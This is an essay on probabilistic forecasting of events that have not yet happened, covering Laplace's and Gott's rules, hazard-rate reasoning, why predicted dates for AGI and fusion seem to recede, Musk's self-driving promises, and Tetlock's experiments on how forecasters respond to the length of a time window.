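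Laplace's rule has a further problem when time has no natural division into trials, because its forecast depends on the division chosen. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 67% chance of being quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. They disagree because, without noticing, they started from different priors. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gave it about 9%.

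Making the trials shorter and shorter brings the answer down to 50%. In the gamma model, this is equivalent to keeping a = 1 and reducing b to zero. After T years without the event, the probability that it does not occur in the next t years becomes T/(T + t), whatever the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil recommend this formula as a replacement for Laplace's rule, but warn that it overestimates the probability of the event when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

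Data can settle such disagreements if the event has happened several times. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 62% and Laplace's rule gave 76%. With fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, the figures were 56% and 61%. For an event that has never happened, the choice of prior matters much more.

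### Fast and slow worlds

The estimated hazard falls even without a gamma distribution. The earlier example of a group split evenly between hazards of 20% and 2% a year can also describe one person who gives equal probability to a fast world, in which the breakthrough is close, and a slow one. Each year without the breakthrough multiplies the odds of the fast world by about 0.84. After ten such years, the probability of the fast world has fallen from 50% to 14%, which lowers the estimated hazard.

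This person's estimate levels off at 2% because the slow world sets a minimum. Emil's estimate keeps falling towards zero because his prior allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero. The two models can agree closely for the first decade and differ widely after a century, so ten years without the event would give little indication of which is better.

Adding a third world, in which the event is impossible, removes the floor. Davidson gave a 20% initial probability to AGI being impossible, then updated on its absence from 1956 to 2020. With a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year if it was possible, the probability that it was impossible rose only to 23%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 20, it rose to 52%. Davidson finds the second update implausibly large and takes it as a reason to doubt that the first-year chance was so high.

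### Predicting from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has proposed a rule that seems to need no prior. Caves (2000) recounts its origin in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. He concluded that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

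Gott's rule gives something of age A a probability of A/(A + t) of lasting a further t years. The same reasoning applies to an event that has not happened, with A as the time that has passed without it. In 1996, Gott used it to predict when the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. His 95% range ran from 1999 to 5077, and the team won in 2005. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the same formula for an event that has not happened, though they derived it differently.

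Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of the 95% version of the rule, which predicts a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. The prediction was correct for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose time in office could be settled, or 94.6%. Of 44 New York shows running on one day in 1993, 40 had closed, and the prediction was correct for all 40. These results support the claim that the range is right about 95% of the time across many cases. But the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so the tests do not show that the rule is much use for any single case.

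The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's reasoning fails at this point. He accepts that a random visitor who doesn't know a thing's age has a 50% chance of seeing it in the first half of its existence. Once the visitor learns the age, the forecast should depend on how long things of that kind tend to last, excluding the durations this one has already exceeded. This is the decay formula again, and it agrees with Gott's rule only if the hazard at every age A is 1/A, which Caves thinks is reasonable only for things with no identifiable time scale.

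Gott's rule gives a 12-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching 24, and a 41% chance of breaking the record of 29.4 years. Caves offered Gott a bet on how long a group of dogs would live, but Physics World reported that Gott thought the terms were biased against the theory and declined. Gott argues that the rule works for a random dog, or for all the dogs in a sample, and that the oldest and youngest are special by definition. This restriction removes most of the rule's value to a forecaster, who nearly always knows the age of the particular case and often knows whether it is unusual.

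The White Sox prediction has the same weakness. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave the team a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that each of the 30 major-league teams had an equal chance every year, and ignoring the long drought, would have given 26%.

Gott agrees that records of similar cases give narrower ranges, and recommends the rule mainly where no such records exist, such as for the survival of intelligent species. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that even there Gott has no right to assume that the human race will not last forever. For an unscheduled event that has not happened, the same assumption gives zero probability to its never happening.

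A related idea is the Lindy effect. Its best-known defender, the essayist Nassim Taleb, claims that for things that do not age physically, such as books and technologies, the expected remaining life grows in proportion to how long they have already lasted. On this view, a book that has been in print for fifty years should have more years in print ahead of it than one published last year.

The hazard at age A is c/A for some constant c, and Gott's rule is the case c = 1. If c = 2, the average remaining life equals the present age. Gott quotes a study of 2,256 world leaders in which a leader's time in power so far was the best predictor of how much longer they would stay.

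The average hazard of surviving books or rulers can fall with age even if no individual one becomes sturdier, as in the gamma model. If each book has its own constant hazard, the fragile ones go out of print early and the survivors are mostly durable. Once the elapsed time t is much longer than b, the average hazard a/(b + t) is close to a/t. Similarly, the long absence of an event can be good evidence that it was always unlikely, even if the passage of time has not made it less likely.

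### Semi-informative priors and the start of the clock

Writing for Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk, Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone in 2021 should have believed about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI yet.

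After 64 years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this estimate because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Anyone who has watched ambitious research projects would have started with a far lower probability. Davidson therefore sets the first year's probability, 1/N, from comparable cases. With a = 1, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n), and Laplace's rule is the case N = 2.

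The comparable cases support a range of estimates. Eleven successful research efforts in Davidson's list took a median of 75 years, but that figure leaves out efforts that failed. Unsolved mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central choice, and calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

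The forecaster also has to choose a date to start counting from. Davidson prefers 1956 but considers several others, including 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Clock starts in 2000 | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 1650 | Clock starts in 5000 BC |
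|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

(The entries are probabilities of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020.)

Choosing 2000 rather than 1956 as the start date changes an initial optimist's forecast considerably but hardly affects an initial sceptic's. The tiny figures for a 5000 BC start depend on giving a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson instead weights ancient years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the thousands of failures before 1956 shrink to between 139 and 220, and the central forecast rises back to about 3%.

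If progress toward AGI depends on researchers or computing power rather than on the calendar, and these are growing quickly, the sixteen years after 2020 contain many more trials than sixteen typical years of the past. Measuring trials by researchers' work instead of calendar years raises Davidson's central forecast for that period from 4% to 8%, and measuring them by computing power raises it to 15%. Combining the approaches, and starting with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, gives 8%. Davidson considers anything from 1% to 18% reasonable. The forecast can fall to 1% only if the first-year probability is very low, because the failures up to 2020 are not enough on their own to lower it that far.

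Davidson designed the framework to leave out any evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI. In 2021, this was useful for finding out how much could be learned from the absence of AGI alone. The framework would be a poor basis for a forecast now, because AI systems' abilities, as shown for example by the mathematical proofs of 2026, are much more informative than the number of years without AGI.

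The clock should not start at a moment chosen for being special. Gott would not apply the rule at a wedding, because guests are there to see a marriage begin. Davidson similarly argues that we should not expect a month-old building to last only about another month, because most buildings last much longer.

### When silence should shorten the wait

Emil's estimate falls because he is unsure of the hazard. The chance for the next drawer in the desk problem rises because the hazard itself grows as the search nears its end. In general, both forces operate together. If a forecaster considers several possible worlds, each with its own hazard curve, then after a quiet period

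slope of the overall hazard = average slope of the hazard across worlds − variance of the hazard across worlds.

The average and the variance use the forecaster's current probabilities for the worlds. The first term describes how the risk itself is changing, and the second describes how fast the forecaster is learning that the risk was lower than it seemed.

| Case | Hazard | Uncertainty about the hazard | Effect of silence on the expected wait |
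|---|---|---|---|
| Atom with a known decay rate | Constant | None | Unchanged |
| Emil's breakthrough | Constant | Large | Longer |
| Timer known to go off after 30 minutes | Zero, then certain | None | Shorter |
| Bus that may have stopped running | Rising if it runs, otherwise zero | Whether it runs at all | Shorter if it is coming, but it is less likely to come |

Caves' counterexamples to Gott's rule include the atom and the timer. An atom with an average life of 20 minutes has a 5% chance of surviving another hour, however old it is. Gott's rule would give a 15-minute-old atom a 20% chance. When a 30-minute timer has run for 20 minutes, exactly ten minutes remain, but the rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more.

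A single figure for the expected wait for the bus would be misleading. If the bus is running, the tourist's average wait falls from 15 minutes at 11:30 to two and a half minutes at 11:55, but the chance that it is coming at all falls from 60% to 20% over the same period.

On a fault that builds up strain, an earthquake tends to become more likely the longer the fault goes without one, as in the Japanese panel's model of the Nankai Trough. This rising hazard affects forecasts even when the date of the last earthquake is unknown. *Time‐dependent renewal‐model probabilities when date of last earthquake is unknown* (2015) compares a model with a rising hazard to one with a constant hazard. For forecasts covering more than about a fifth of the average gap between earthquakes, the rising-hazard model typically gives probabilities more than 10% higher, in relative terms.

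New technologies often combine growing inputs with great uncertainty about how much is needed. The growth raises the estimated hazard, while the uncertainty makes the estimate fall with each quiet year. At the start, the variance of Emil's beliefs lowers his estimate by about 1.2 percentage points a year. If he also thought that progress was adding half a point a year to the hazard in every world, his estimate would fall for the first five quiet years. By then he would have ruled out most of the high hazards, and another quiet year would lower his estimate by less than progress raised it, so the estimate would begin to rise.

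The chance of success in the next year can also rise first and fall later. Davidson simulated a project that must complete several steps in sequence, each of unknown difficulty, with an observer who can see only whether the whole project has succeeded. The chance is very low at first, because the early steps cannot all be finished yet. It rises to a peak as completion becomes possible, then slowly declines as continued failure suggests that at least one of the steps is very hard.

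## Can an event stay the same number of years away?

Under some beliefs about an event, the median time remaining should stay the same for as long as the event doesn't happen, and under others it should grow. A receding date is therefore not proof of bad forecasting, although critics treat it as proof when they complain that artificial intelligence, like fusion power in the old joke, is thirty years away and always will be. How fast the median date should recede depends on only two points of the hazard curve.

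### How fast the median date moves

Let s be today's date and M the median date, by which the event is 50% likely. If the event has not happened by s, the survival probability has to halve between s and M. The cumulative hazard over that stretch is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69:

H(M) − H(s) = ln 2.

The total stays at 0.69 however long the quiet lasts. Each quiet day removes some hazard from the near end of the stretch, so M has to move later until it has taken in the same amount at the far end. If the hazard at M is half of today's, M moves two days for every day that passes. Taking the slope of both sides with respect to s gives the general rule:

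speed of the median date = h(s) / h(M).

The median date's speed is in years per year, and the median time remaining changes at this speed minus one. *The Decreasing Percentile Residual Life Aging Notion* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Shaked, 2010) proves an equivalent result for any percentile, such as the date by which the event is 25% likely.

The invented forecaster's hazard is 10.5% a year in 2027 and 11.2% in 2030–2034, the period that contains the median date. On 1 January 2027, the median is about 6.0 years away. If 2027 passes without the breakthrough, the median moves later by 10.5/11.2, or 0.94 years, to about 6.95 years after the start of 2027. On 1 January 2028 it is therefore still almost six years away. The hazard in 2028 is 12.6%, so another year without the breakthrough moves the median by more than a year, to just past the end of 2034. If the hazard stays at 11.2% beyond 2034,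 the median is about 6.1 years away on 1 January 2029. All three answers of "about six years" follow from the deadline forecasts made in January 2027, so the repetition need not mean that the forecaster was inattentive.

When the hazard is about to drop, the median date can move back by many days for each day that passes. The Polymarket prices of 21 February 2026 for a US strike on Iran implied a median date of about 19 March. If there had been no strike and no other news, the median would have reached 31 March by about 3 March. Each further day without a strike or other news would then have moved the median back by about 17 days, because the implied hazard was 2.5% a day in March but only 0.14% a day after March. By 19 March, the median would have reached the end of December.

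### What a constant distance requires

The median time remaining stays the same only if the hazard now equals the hazard at the median date. The simplest case is a constant hazard of known size. For example, a tritium atom has a half-life of 12.3 years, so as long as it has not decayed, its median decay date is 12.3 years away.

If a technology is always twenty years away in this sense, its hazard is 0.69/20, or about 3.5% a year. The chance of no arrival halves every twenty years, so the chance of sixty years without an arrival is one in eight, which is unlikely but not very surprising. It is still evidence against the forecast, because someone whose median was always 200 years away would have given the same outcome an 81% chance. By Bayes' rule, the sixty years without an arrival multiply the odds in favour of the longer estimate by about 6.5.

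An event can stay the same number of years away even when its hazard varies, because more than one probability distribution can have the same median remaining life (*On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties*, 2005). Suppose research funding alternates between ten-year booms, when the hazard is 6% a year, and ten-year droughts, when it is about 0.9%. Any twenty-year stretch then contains the same total hazard, so the median time to the event is twenty years on every date.

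Other beliefs lead to quite different paths. Everyone in the table starts with a median of twenty years and learns only that the event has not happened.

| Belief at the start | Median time remaining after 10 quiet years | After 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| A project on a schedule (a bell curve centred on year 20, with a standard deviation of 5 years) | 10.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Equal probability for each of the next 40 years | 15 years | 10 years |
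| Constant hazard of known size | 20 years | 20 years |
| 25% chance that the event is impossible, otherwise a constant hazard | 28 years | No median |
| Constant hazard of unknown size (gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 20) | 30 years | 40 years |

After twenty years without the event, the fourth forecaster's probability that it is impossible has risen to 50%. The forecast no longer has a median, so the forecaster can't honestly say how many years away the event is.

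Nobody knows the hazard of a new technology as precisely as physicists know tritium's, so the last two rows are more realistic. *The Median Residual Lifetime* shows that with a gamma prior, the median time remaining grows linearly as years pass without the event, because each such year lowers the estimated hazard. Ten years without the event add ten years to the median if a = 1, but less than nine months if a = 10.

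A forecaster who doesn't know the hazard and says "twenty years" in 2000 and again in 2010 must therefore have had good news in between. In the last row of the table, the news has to raise the estimated hazard by half to bring 30 years back to 20. After sixty years without the event, it has to raise the hazard fourfold, which is possible because a field may well make that much progress in sixty years. If the forecaster expected the progress all along, the original hazard curve already included it, and the distance can stay the same without any surprises.

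Unexpected progress is a less convincing explanation for a forecast that stays at "twenty years" if it has to recur. A consistent forecaster's curve already includes the progress they expect, so they cannot expect further news to be good on balance. It would be unremarkable for unexpected progress to cancel the effect of silence in one decade, but quite a coincidence for it to do so several decades in a row. A simpler explanation would be that the forecaster says "twenty years" out of habit.

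At the opposite extreme, some forecasters keep the date fixed. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, so the predicted wait shrinks by one year every year. If 2029 is his median, the fixed date implies either that he thought early success nearly impossible, or that good news kept offsetting the small delays he should have added as time passed without success.

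### Predictions of human-level AI

The best-known test of the complaint about AI is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from publications since 1950 and reduced each to a single year, for example by using the midpoint if a prediction gave a range. In 34 of the 95, AI was predicted to arrive 16 to 25 years later. This was the most common interval, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside it, and experts' predictions often differed by fifty years.

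Armstrong and Sotala suggest that predictions may cluster around twenty years because that date implies the forecaster's work will soon matter, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check. They also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and several people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

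Armstrong then grouped the predictions by occupation. He found that 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years out, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Although these percentages are based on small samples, the cluster seems to come more from the people most enthusiastic about AGI than from AI researchers in general.

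A cluster at twenty years would support the complaint only if it persisted over time. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked this in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, using a cleaned version of the same collection. It removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years, which left 65 predictions. The correlation between a prediction's date and the number of years to AI was only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. AI Impacts says this is unsurprising, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

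All six predictions from before 1980, however, put AI closer than the whole collection's median of 30 years away, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Among AI researchers other than AGI specialists, the median predicted date moved from 1988 in seven statements from before 2000, most of them very early, to 2051 in sixteen later ones. That 63-year shift is almost certainly longer than the time between the two sets of statements, so for this group AI seems to have moved further away. A forecaster who learned from decades passing without AI would also have come to expect a longer wait.

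This doesn't show in the overall figures because the mix of people changed. The collection has no AGI specialists from before 2000. In later statements, their median date was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. As they joined, they lowered the average distance while the earlier group was becoming more cautious. With so few early predictions, this is only a plausible reading, but it shows how the average distance can stay steady even if no individual's view does.

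Public statements are also a biased sample of opinion, since people with exciting views have more reason to publish them. AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar groups. The surveys gave later dates in about half the comparisons, and the overall difference was roughly a decade.

### Do forecasters place AI within their own lifetimes?

If each generation of forecasters expected AI shortly before its own death, the predicted date would keep moving later as new generations arrived. For example, if forecasters typically make their predictions at 45 and expect to live to 80, new predictions will always put AI about 35 years away, even if no forecaster ever changes their date.

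The writer Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes–Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to the computer scientist Pattie Maes's informal survey of people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. Their predicted dates matched the years they would turn seventy. Kelly says the data was not kept, so nobody can check the result.

The evidence is against the idea that people predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the expected death. The idea also implies that older forecasters would expect AI in far fewer years than younger ones, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI. AI Impacts suggests that the pattern may still hold for technologies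 that could save the forecaster from dying more directly than human-level AI could, such as copying a mind.

*Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review of more recent forecasts, finds that most medians lie 10 to 40 years ahead. It warns that some of this similarity could come from information cascades, in which people copy one another's estimates. It also finds that estimates have generally been getting shorter, a trend that forecasters can study more carefully using surveys repeated since 2016.

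### Fusion power

Many forecasts of fusion power have been too early. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that expected Europe to have about 250 fusion plants within twenty years, by 1980. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 forecast by David Rose, who thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion could reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, in 1993–2003.

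In *Fusion power's future*, the physicist Peter Turchi (2022) recalls that the reactor was predicted to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away after twenty years, and thirty after thirty. Turchi offers this as a sharper version of the joke and suspects that enthusiasm drives predictions about immature technologies. But the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule would have produced exactly these medians, so a forecaster who knew only how long researchers had been trying without success should have given the same answers.

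Published statements follow a less regular pattern. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 statements from 1985 to 2022 and fitted curves to the predicted numbers of years remaining. The table shows their figures for a first demonstration plant as dates.

| Approximate date of statements | Years to a demonstration plant | Implied date | Movement over the decade |
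|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | – |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 19 years later |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 9.5 years later |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | None |

In the 1990s, the predicted date moved later by nearly two years for every year that passed. If one person had made all the statements, that pattern would match the forecaster with an unknown hazard in the last row of the earlier table, and the pattern in the 2000s would match a constant hazard. In the 2010s the date stayed the same, which would require good news or a hazard expected to rise. Takeda and colleagues point to good news, including progress on large public projects and the arrival of private companies, though they cannot say how much either contributed.

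The table makes the record look smoother than it is. When Takeda and colleagues fitted straight lines, the predicted time remaining shrank by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones, but neither trend was statistically significant. Curves that rise and then fall fitted significantly better. The collection also counts as forecasts about a dozen papers that merely repeat the joke, nearly all of them in the figures for commercial plants. One of these mentioned the idea that fusion is always fifty years away in order to dispel it, but the data include it as a fifty-year forecast.

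Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot predicted dates for fusion against the dates the predictions were made and fit straight lines to them. They expect the lines to meet the present when fusion arrives, and conclude that a conventional reactor, which confines its fuel with magnets, will not be available in the foreseeable future. This inference fails for an event with a constant hazard. The median predicted date for such an event stays the same number of years away until the event happens, so the line of forecasts never approaches the present beforehand. A steady gap between the forecast date and the current date is therefore a poor reason either to expect arrival soon or to rule it out.

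Rafelski and Steinmetz also make physical arguments against such reactors, and these arguments deserve more weight than the plot. They favour other designs and say they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to the giant ITER project were operating before 2039, which would put fusion about thirteen years away.

Some missed dates depended on conditions that were never met. According to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications*, a 1976 US fusion plan warned that funding at the levels later provided would never produce a result. The US budget averaged $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982, then fell to $300–400 million a year in 2000–2012. A forecaster who had said "twenty years, if the money comes" could justifiably move the date when the money didn't come. The cut was bad news, so the delay it caused has to be separated from the delay that time passing without news would cause.

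People who say that fusion is always the same number of years away also often treat several events as one. A laboratory experiment that releases more energy than it absorbs, a demonstration plant and a profitable power station arrive at different times. No magnetic device has yet produced more fusion energy than went into heating its fuel, but a laser facility in California achieved a controlled fusion burn in 2022. A forecast of that burn could have come true while people kept saying that fusion power stations were as many years away as ever.

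### One person's promises about self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts for Tesla offer a cleaner test, because the same person has made them about roughly the same event. In December 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that Tesla's chief executive expected a fully autonomous car, able to drive on any road in any condition, within two years. In May 2022, Musk said that Teslas would not need a driver the following year, according to *Musk Says Teslas Will Be Fully-Autonomous, Not Require Driver Next Year* (Nedelea, 2022). *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports his latest forecast, a 99% chance that Teslas will drive without supervision everywhere on Earth in 2027. Jalopnik, a car website, has compiled a list of such promises going back to 2013.

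This record is much harder to defend than the one for fusion because the forecast distances are shorter. Under a constant hazard, the chance of no arrival halves each time the median distance elapses. For a technology that is always twenty years away, that chance halves three times in sixty years, to 1 in 8. If Musk's median had been one year throughout the eleven years from December 2015 to December 2026, the chance would have halved eleven times, to about 1 in 2,000.

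Musk may not have meant the dates as medians. An executive can announce a target to motivate engineers or attract buyers without thinking it likely, and such a target doesn't imply a probability that can be checked. The 99% figure is harder to explain as a target. If he had been equally confident in his 2015 and 2022 promises, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of both failing would have been 1 in 10,000. At 80% confidence, it would still have been only 4%.

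Suppose someone began in December 2015 with a median of two years and an unknown constant hazard (a = 1 and b = 2). After eleven years without the technology arriving, their median time remaining would be 13 years, and their probability of arrival within the next year would be about 7%. To raise that probability to the new figure of 99%, they would need evidence about 1,300 times more likely if the technology will arrive within the year than if it will not.

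Tesla's small Robotaxi fleet, which runs in limited zones, is some evidence of progress, so 7% is probably too low for anyone who has followed the cars' development. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported in October 2026 that the company was aiming for the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, and only for cars that join the fleet inside those zones. Since Tesla plans to reach this far smaller goal by the middle of 2027, it has given little reason for 99% confidence that its cars will drive everywhere on Earth by December.

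Tesla's move to a smaller goal also makes the forecasts harder to score, because a car that drives itself inside a mapped zone might satisfy a loose reading of some earlier promises. A comparison of one person's forecasts over time has to use the same definition of the event throughout.

### Different people and remembered failures

The slippage rule applies to successive forecasts by one person. If one researcher says in 1970 that AI will come in 1990, and another says in 1990 that it will come in 2010, these forecasts don't show that either researcher broke the rule. The first forecast was wrong, but the second researcher may always have thought it too optimistic. Such a record is still evidence about how well the field forecasts, and it gives the second researcher a reason to be cautious.

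A missed date is also weaker evidence of error than it looks, because half of a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass without the event. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 AI predictions whose dates had already passed. They noted that the distances of these predictions, meaning how many years away they put AI, resembled those of the rest, so newer predictions might share the same faults. But a prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 32 years away. The failed predictions therefore had to have short or middling distances, however good the forecasting was, which makes the resemblance hard to interpret.

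Lists of broken promises introduce a stronger bias. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) quotes fusion companies that missed their deadlines. Helion predicted that it would reach scientific breakeven by 2017, Tri Alpha promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and Lockheed said in 2014 that it would have a prototype in five years. The quotations are good evidence against those particular promises, but Manheimer chose them because the deadlines had been missed, so they cannot show what share of company forecasts fail.

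There is also a selection effect, because people stop telling the joke about technologies that have arrived. Suppose that eight technologies each have a constant hazard of 3.5% a year and that forecasters correctly put each of them twenty years away until it arrives. After sixty years, one of the eight will still be missing on average, and the chance that at least one is missing is 66%. Forecasters will have said that a missing technology was twenty years away for all sixty years, without making a mistake. For example, Turchi recalls people saying that electric rocket propulsion was thirty years away and always would be, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

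## How people respond to the length of the window

Someone who says "twenty years" decade after decade may be reporting how plausible the event feels, without much thought about how much could happen in twenty years. Researchers can test for this by asking about the same event over windows of different lengths. The best-known test appears in *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

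### The Assad experiment

The participants came from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of people took part, and each year the organisers moved the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group of superforecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. They did the same with ordinary forecasters.

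| Forecasters | Three months | Six months | Six months, if the hazard is constant | Six months, if the hazard is constant but unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 64% | 57% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 26% |

The last two columns start from the three-month answer. The final column assumes the forecaster is as unsure of the hazard as Emil was about his breakthrough (a gamma prior with a = 1), so the probability should rise less. The superforecasters came within two points of the figure in that column, and the ordinary forecasters missed it by 16 points.

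Disagreement within a group lowers the expected figure too. If everyone assumes a constant hazard, the group's average forecast should rise between three months and six by the average of p(1 − p), where p is each person's three-month forecast. Someone at 50% should add 25 points, and someone at 1% or 99% should add only one. The superforecasters' rise of nine points fits this model if their three-month forecasts had a standard deviation of about 19 points, which is plausible. A rise of one point would require nearly every ordinary forecaster to be about 99% sure one way or the other.

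Nobody answered both questions, so no individual broke the ordering rule, and the superforecasters could not have adjusted one answer to fit the other. They must have considered the length of the window unprompted.

The experiment doesn't show which of the ordinary forecasters' answers was wrong. If 41% was right for six months and the hazard was constant, the three-month probability should have been 23%. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, which suggests that 40% within three months was much too high, though a single outcome is weak evidence.

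Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others published the original research in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). The Assad question is its most extreme example. On the other questions, ordinary forecasters responded to the scope of what they were judging, though less than they should have. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes this scope sensitivity as a skill that superforecasters acquired, and applies the term to regions and quantities as well as time.

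Accounts of the experiment differ slightly. The book gives the windows as three and six months, but in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of recorded seminars, Tetlock (2015) gave them as six and twelve. The longer window is twice the shorter in both versions, so a constant hazard would give the same figures.

### Answering an easier question

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that most forecasters would neglect the length of the window. In earlier research, people put about the same value on preventing the deaths of 2,000 migrating birds as on preventing 200,000. Kahneman thought they pictured a dying bird and reported how strongly they felt about it, which didn't depend on the number of birds. On this view, scope insensitivity is an example of attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one.

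The easier version of the Assad question is whether the arguments for his fall outweigh those against it. In early 2012, large parts of the Syrian army were deserting and the fighting had reached the capital, but the regime still had well-armed supporters and strong allies abroad. A forecaster might find the two sides about equal and settle on 50%. Because none of those arguments involves a deadline, the same 50% would seem to fit three months, six months or two years.

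*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in more detail. People first judge a propensity, such as how unstable a regime is or how badly a government wants a nuclear weapon. A propensity has no time limit and no natural maximum, so there is no obvious way to turn it into a number between 0% and 100%. People then anchor on the number they choose for the first window and adjust it too little when the window gets longer.

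This account predicts that people who see only one window should give nearly the same answer whatever its length, because nothing reminds them that length matters. People who see several windows side by side should raise their answers for the longer ones, but not by enough.

### When one person judges several windows

Tetlock put the second kind of question to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one test explosion as proof. Each group considered 21 candidates, including one entry for terrorist and other non-state groups. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 specialized in border disputes.

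Everyone's instructions included a reminder that "Cumulative risk estimates can never go down over time" and a question about how slowly or rapidly the risk would rise. All the windows had ended by 2022.

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers: specialists' average | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| New nuclear powers: other forecasters' average | 6% | 10% | 17% |
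| New nuclear powers: what happened | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| Border changes: specialists' average | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| Border changes: other forecasters' average | 7% | 12% | 20% |
| Border changes: what happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |

(These averages combine figures that the paper gives separately for events that did and did not happen. The rows for what happened count each event once for every forecast made about it.)

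People plainly took the length of the window into account here, as the average forecast rose by four points between 5 and 10 years and by another eight between 10 and 25. To see whether these increases were large enough, Tetlock and colleagues took each person's five-year forecast and calculated what a constant hazard would imply for the longer windows. Someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for twenty-five. The actual answers differed from the calculated ones by eight percentage points on average. They differed by ten points from the predictions of the rival theory, that people add up the risk (20%, 40%, 100%).

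The size of these misses is hard to interpret because the forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10%. They had to round small risks, and 65% of all their answers were zero. A perfectly consistent person who estimated a risk of 0.9% a year would have rounded the three answers to 0%, 10% and 20%. The calculation would start from that 0% and give zero for every window, so this person would appear badly wrong.

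The forecasts that started at 10% or more are a fairer test, and most of them rose more slowly than a constant hazard implies. So the effect still seems to appear when people see all the windows at once, but it is much weaker than in the Assad experiment.

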